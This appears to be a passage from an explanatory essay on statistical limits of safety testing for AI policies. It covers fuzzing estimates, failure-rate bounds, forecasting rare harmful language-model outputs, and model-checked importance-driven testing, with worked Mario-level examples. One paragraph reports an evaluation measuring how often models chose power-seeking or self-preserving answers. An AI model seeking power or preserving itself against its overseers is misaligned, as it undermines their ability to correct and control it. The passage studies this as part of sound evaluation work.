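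The researchers tested the correction by fuzzing eight real programs. In one 24-hour session on the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code were reached exactly once, but by only 59 runs. When the researchers ran the same number of inputs again, 58 of those inputs reached new code. Across the eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was one fifth of the ordinary estimate's.

Both versions are estimates and can be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance of encountering an unseen type of failure. The bound stays valid even if the tester recalculates it after every run and stops whenever the result looks good enough.

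### Why neither figure applies to a safety suite

Suppose a policy passes all 31 test cases for the third level. Putting n = 31 into the exact formula gives a bound of 9.2 per cent, but this percentage does not describe any actual failure rate. The search chose the 31 states because they are dangerous, so the policy may fail more often in them than in ordinary play. But the search also left out whole stretches of the level, so the policy may instead fail more often in ordinary play. In the invented level, for example, a policy can pass all four tests and still die in 94 per cent of the episodes that reach the pit.

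Repeating the tests doesn't help, because running each one ten times gives 310 runs from the same 31 starting states. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) objects to published AI evaluations on the same grounds, that repeated attempts at one task can't substitute for independent trials.

The Good-Turing estimate gives an absurd result for the simple suite. The suite contains each boundary state once, so f₁ equals n and the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of state is 100 per cent. The result would be the same for any level, because it comes from how the Graz group builds its suites.

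A tester who wants a valid bound can save states at random moments of ordinary episodes and start tests from those. The result applies to a typical moment of play. Such a sample would contain few boundary states, so it can't replace the suite, but its result can be reported alongside the suite's.

Fuzzers cause a related problem because they choose new tests based on the results of old ones. In 2018, Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well even for AFL, a fuzzer that mutates the inputs that reached new code. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates systematically understate the risk, because such a fuzzer's chance of hitting a particular bug rises as it learns from earlier tests. An engineer who relies on these estimates might stop testing long before the risk falls to the intended level. MDPFuzz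 and CureFuzz also adapt to earlier results, so neither formula can simply be applied to their tests.

### When the conditions or the policy change

The 0.3 per cent bound from 1,000 clean episodes holds only for the conditions under which the policy played them. Suppose the game later adds a checkpoint, and 5 per cent of episodes start there. The policy might fail in every one of those, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.3 + 5, or about 5.3 per cent. If a change only makes familiar situations more or less common, and no kind of episode becomes more than twice as frequent, the failure rate can at most double.

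An opponent who looks for weaknesses changes the conditions on purpose, as the Go researchers did. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the guarantee to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

Retraining produces a different policy, so the count of clean episodes must restart from zero. Testing new versions until one passes also makes it more likely that a version passes by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). To compensate, the developer can divide the allowed 5 per cent chance of a false pass by the number of versions. With 20 versions, the bound on each version's failure rate becomes about 6/n, so the developer needs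 twice as many clean episodes for the same claim.

### Forecasting failures rarer than any in the test set

A tester who knows how close each test came to failing, and not only whether it passed, can extrapolate to rarer cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a few hundred or thousand queries before releasing a model that then receives billions.

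A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced only harmless answers in testing may still have a probability of one in a million. With enough queries, a bad answer becomes likely even when each probability is small. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the probability of at least one is about 86 per cent.

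The forecast uses the ten test queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions once the scores are high enough. The researchers extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

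Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. A straight line in ψ means that each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by two thirds again. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2 per cent) for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7 per cent) for the worst in 100,000.

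In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely four Claude models from 2024 were to produce a particular harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

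Another experiment varied the instructions that set up a model for a job, such as sales or medical advice, and measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers need forecasts for the cases where no instruction in the test set has made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

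Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when users adapt their queries to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries were sampled.

The extrapolation method would be hard to apply to a deterministic Mario agent, because each starting state would have a failure probability of either 0 or 1, which doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. If the game had enough randomness, a tester could measure failure rates from many starting states and extrapolate from the highest rates to untested states. The extrapolation would probably miss an isolated danger, such as one misplaced pit.

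### Proving untested states safe with a model

All of these statistical conclusions are about how often something happens, and none of them clears a particular state. For that, a tester needs to know what each action can lead to. The importance-driven testing of Pranger and colleagues starts from a complete Markov decision process, with every state, every action and every transition probability. The policy has to be deterministic, but the tester doesn't need to see inside it and only asks which action it takes in a given state. (The verifier that Lu and colleagues use in their repairs examines the network itself.)

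The method uses a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of staying safe from each state, to produce two estimates. The optimistic estimate e_opt(s) is the probability of staying safe from state s if the agent always takes the safest action. The pessimistic estimate e_pes(s) is the probability if the agent always takes the most dangerous action. Any policy's true probability of staying safe from s lies between the two.

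The tester sets a required probability δ. If e_pes(s) is at least δ, the program marks s as safe. If e_opt(s) is below δ, it marks s as a failure state. All other states remain undecided.

The program then ranks the states by how much the choice of action matters. For each state, it calculates the best possible chance of staying safe after each action. The state's rank is the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. The rank is 1 if one action is fatal and another is harmless, and 0 if the choice makes no difference.

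Next, the program looks up the policy's actions in the highest-ranked states and deletes the other actions there from the model. It recalculates both estimates for all states, ranks the states again and repeats the process. Deleting actions never raises e_opt or lowers e_pes. The program stops when the two estimates differ by less than a small amount ε in every state. This must happen eventually, because once every choice is fixed, only one behaviour is left and the estimates are equal.

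### An example with four states

Take a short invented stretch of a Mario level. State s₁ is the ground before a pit, s₂ is the edge of the pit, s₃ is a platform above it, and s₄ is a narrow ledge on the far side. A jump from the ledge ends in the pit 2 per cent of the time. Let δ be 0.95 and ε be 0.05. Before the program has asked the policy anything, the values are:

| State | Running leads to | Jumping leads to | e_opt | e_pes | Rank |
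|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | pit | s₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s₃ | s₄ | s₄ | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| s₄ | goal | goal (98%) or pit (2%) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

States s₃ and s₄ are already safe, because even the worst choices there leave a 98 per cent chance of survival. State s₁ has a pessimistic estimate of 0, since an agent could run to the edge and then into the pit. But its rank is also 0, because neither action in s₁ prevents the agent from continuing safely. Only the decision in s₂ matters so far.

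If the policy jumps in s₂, the program removes running from the actions available in that state, and e_pes(s₂) rises to 0.98. Both actions in s₁ now lead to states with a pessimistic estimate of 0.98, so s₁ is safe too. Testing the policy only in s₂ is therefore enough to classify all four states.

If the policy runs in s₂ instead, both estimates there become 0 and s₂ is a failure state. Running in s₁ now leads to certain death, so the rank of s₁ rises from 0 to 1 and the program checks the policy's action there next. s₁ is safe if the policy jumps and a failure state if it runs. The program thus traces a failure backwards until it finds the states from which the policy avoids it.

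In the first case, the program never queried the policy in s₁, s₃ or s₄. It didn't need to, because the pessimistic estimate already assumes the worst action in each of these states, and the real policy can do no worse. Passing a test suite doesn't provide such a bound for untested states.

### Results on three tasks

Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a gridworld with 196 states, one for each combination of 49 cells and four directions the agent can face. Slippery tiles surround a patch of lava, and an agent that tries to move forward from one of these tiles reaches the intended cell only a third of the time. The researchers required the agent to avoid the lava with certainty.

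For a policy trained from a single starting state, the program queried 33 decisions in five rounds and classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as failure states. When it picked decisions at random instead of by rank, it had to query almost all the states on average. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible, and the program proved this in one round. This fits earlier evidence that varied training starts improve behaviour in unfamiliar states, although it compares only two policies.

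The second task, flying a drone between buildings in wind, had 25,517 states and a required safety probability of 0.95. The researchers tested one policy for each of five wind settings. At the three lower settings, the policies were safe from every state where safety was possible. At the two highest, they were unsafe from 15 and 775 such states.

Random testing was less informative about the same policies. With a budget of 50,000 queries, it produced an average of 613 failed tests at the second-highest wind setting, but the policy was at fault in only 15 states at that setting. Most of the failed tests therefore probably came from states where no policy could reach the required safety, or from bad luck with the wind. The model separates these cases automatically.

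The ranking cut the program's running time by about 85 per cent in the lightest wind, from 1,793 to 269 seconds, but by only about 40 per cent in the strongest, from 4,016 to 2,422 seconds.

The method can also check performance. In a 426-state model of part of Barcelona, the agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps, and the program found several crossings where one policy took a wrong turn. The same kind of check would catch a Mario agent that gets stuck.

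### What clustering gives up

The third safety task was the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states. To save time, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranked states into clusters and ran the policy from a fifth of the states in each. The program marked a whole cluster as unsafe if any run ended in a collision, and as safe otherwise. With an average of 25 states per cluster, clustering needed up to five times fewer tests and reduced the total time from 127 to 86 minutes.

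A cluster marked unsafe may contain many safe states, which leads to extra testing in later rounds. Marking a cluster safe when it contains unsafe states is more serious. In a cluster of 25 states, the program tests 5. If the policy fails from only one of the 25, the tests miss it 80 per cent of the time, and if it fails from five, they miss all five 29 per cent of the time. The program then treats the cluster as safe when it calculates the estimates for earlier states, so the mistake can spread to those estimates.

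With clustering, a state labelled "safe" is therefore no longer proven safe. The method relies on the assumption that a policy behaves similarly in similar states, which testers also make when they generalise from a passed suite. This assumption is reasonable where failures form blocks, but Lin and colleagues also found isolated failures.

### When the model is wrong

Even without clustering, the proof applies only to the model. If a jump from the ledge in the four-state example fails 10 per cent of the time, rather than the 2 per cent the model assumes, a policy that jumps there survives with probability 0.9, although the program has "proved" at least 0.98. Further calculation with the same model would not reveal the error.

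A model of Mario would also have to be far smaller than the set of possible screens, for example by recording only Mario's position and speed and the positions of enemies. Each state of the model would then correspond to many screens. The network takes the screen as input, so it might choose to jump for one screen and run for another that the model treats as the same state. If the program checked the network's output for only one of those screens, it could delete an action that the policy takes on another. Pranger and colleagues plan to work on such simplified models and on learning models from experience.

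The 3/n bound can at least make a learned model's estimates more conservative. Suppose a tester makes 100 jumps from the ledge and none ends in the pit. The true failure probability could still be as high as 3 per cent, so the model should use that value rather than zero. The pessimistic estimate for the ledge is then 0.97, still above the required 0.95. After only 50 jumps without a failure, the bound is 5.8 per cent and the estimate drops to 0.942, so the program would have to query the policy for its action there.
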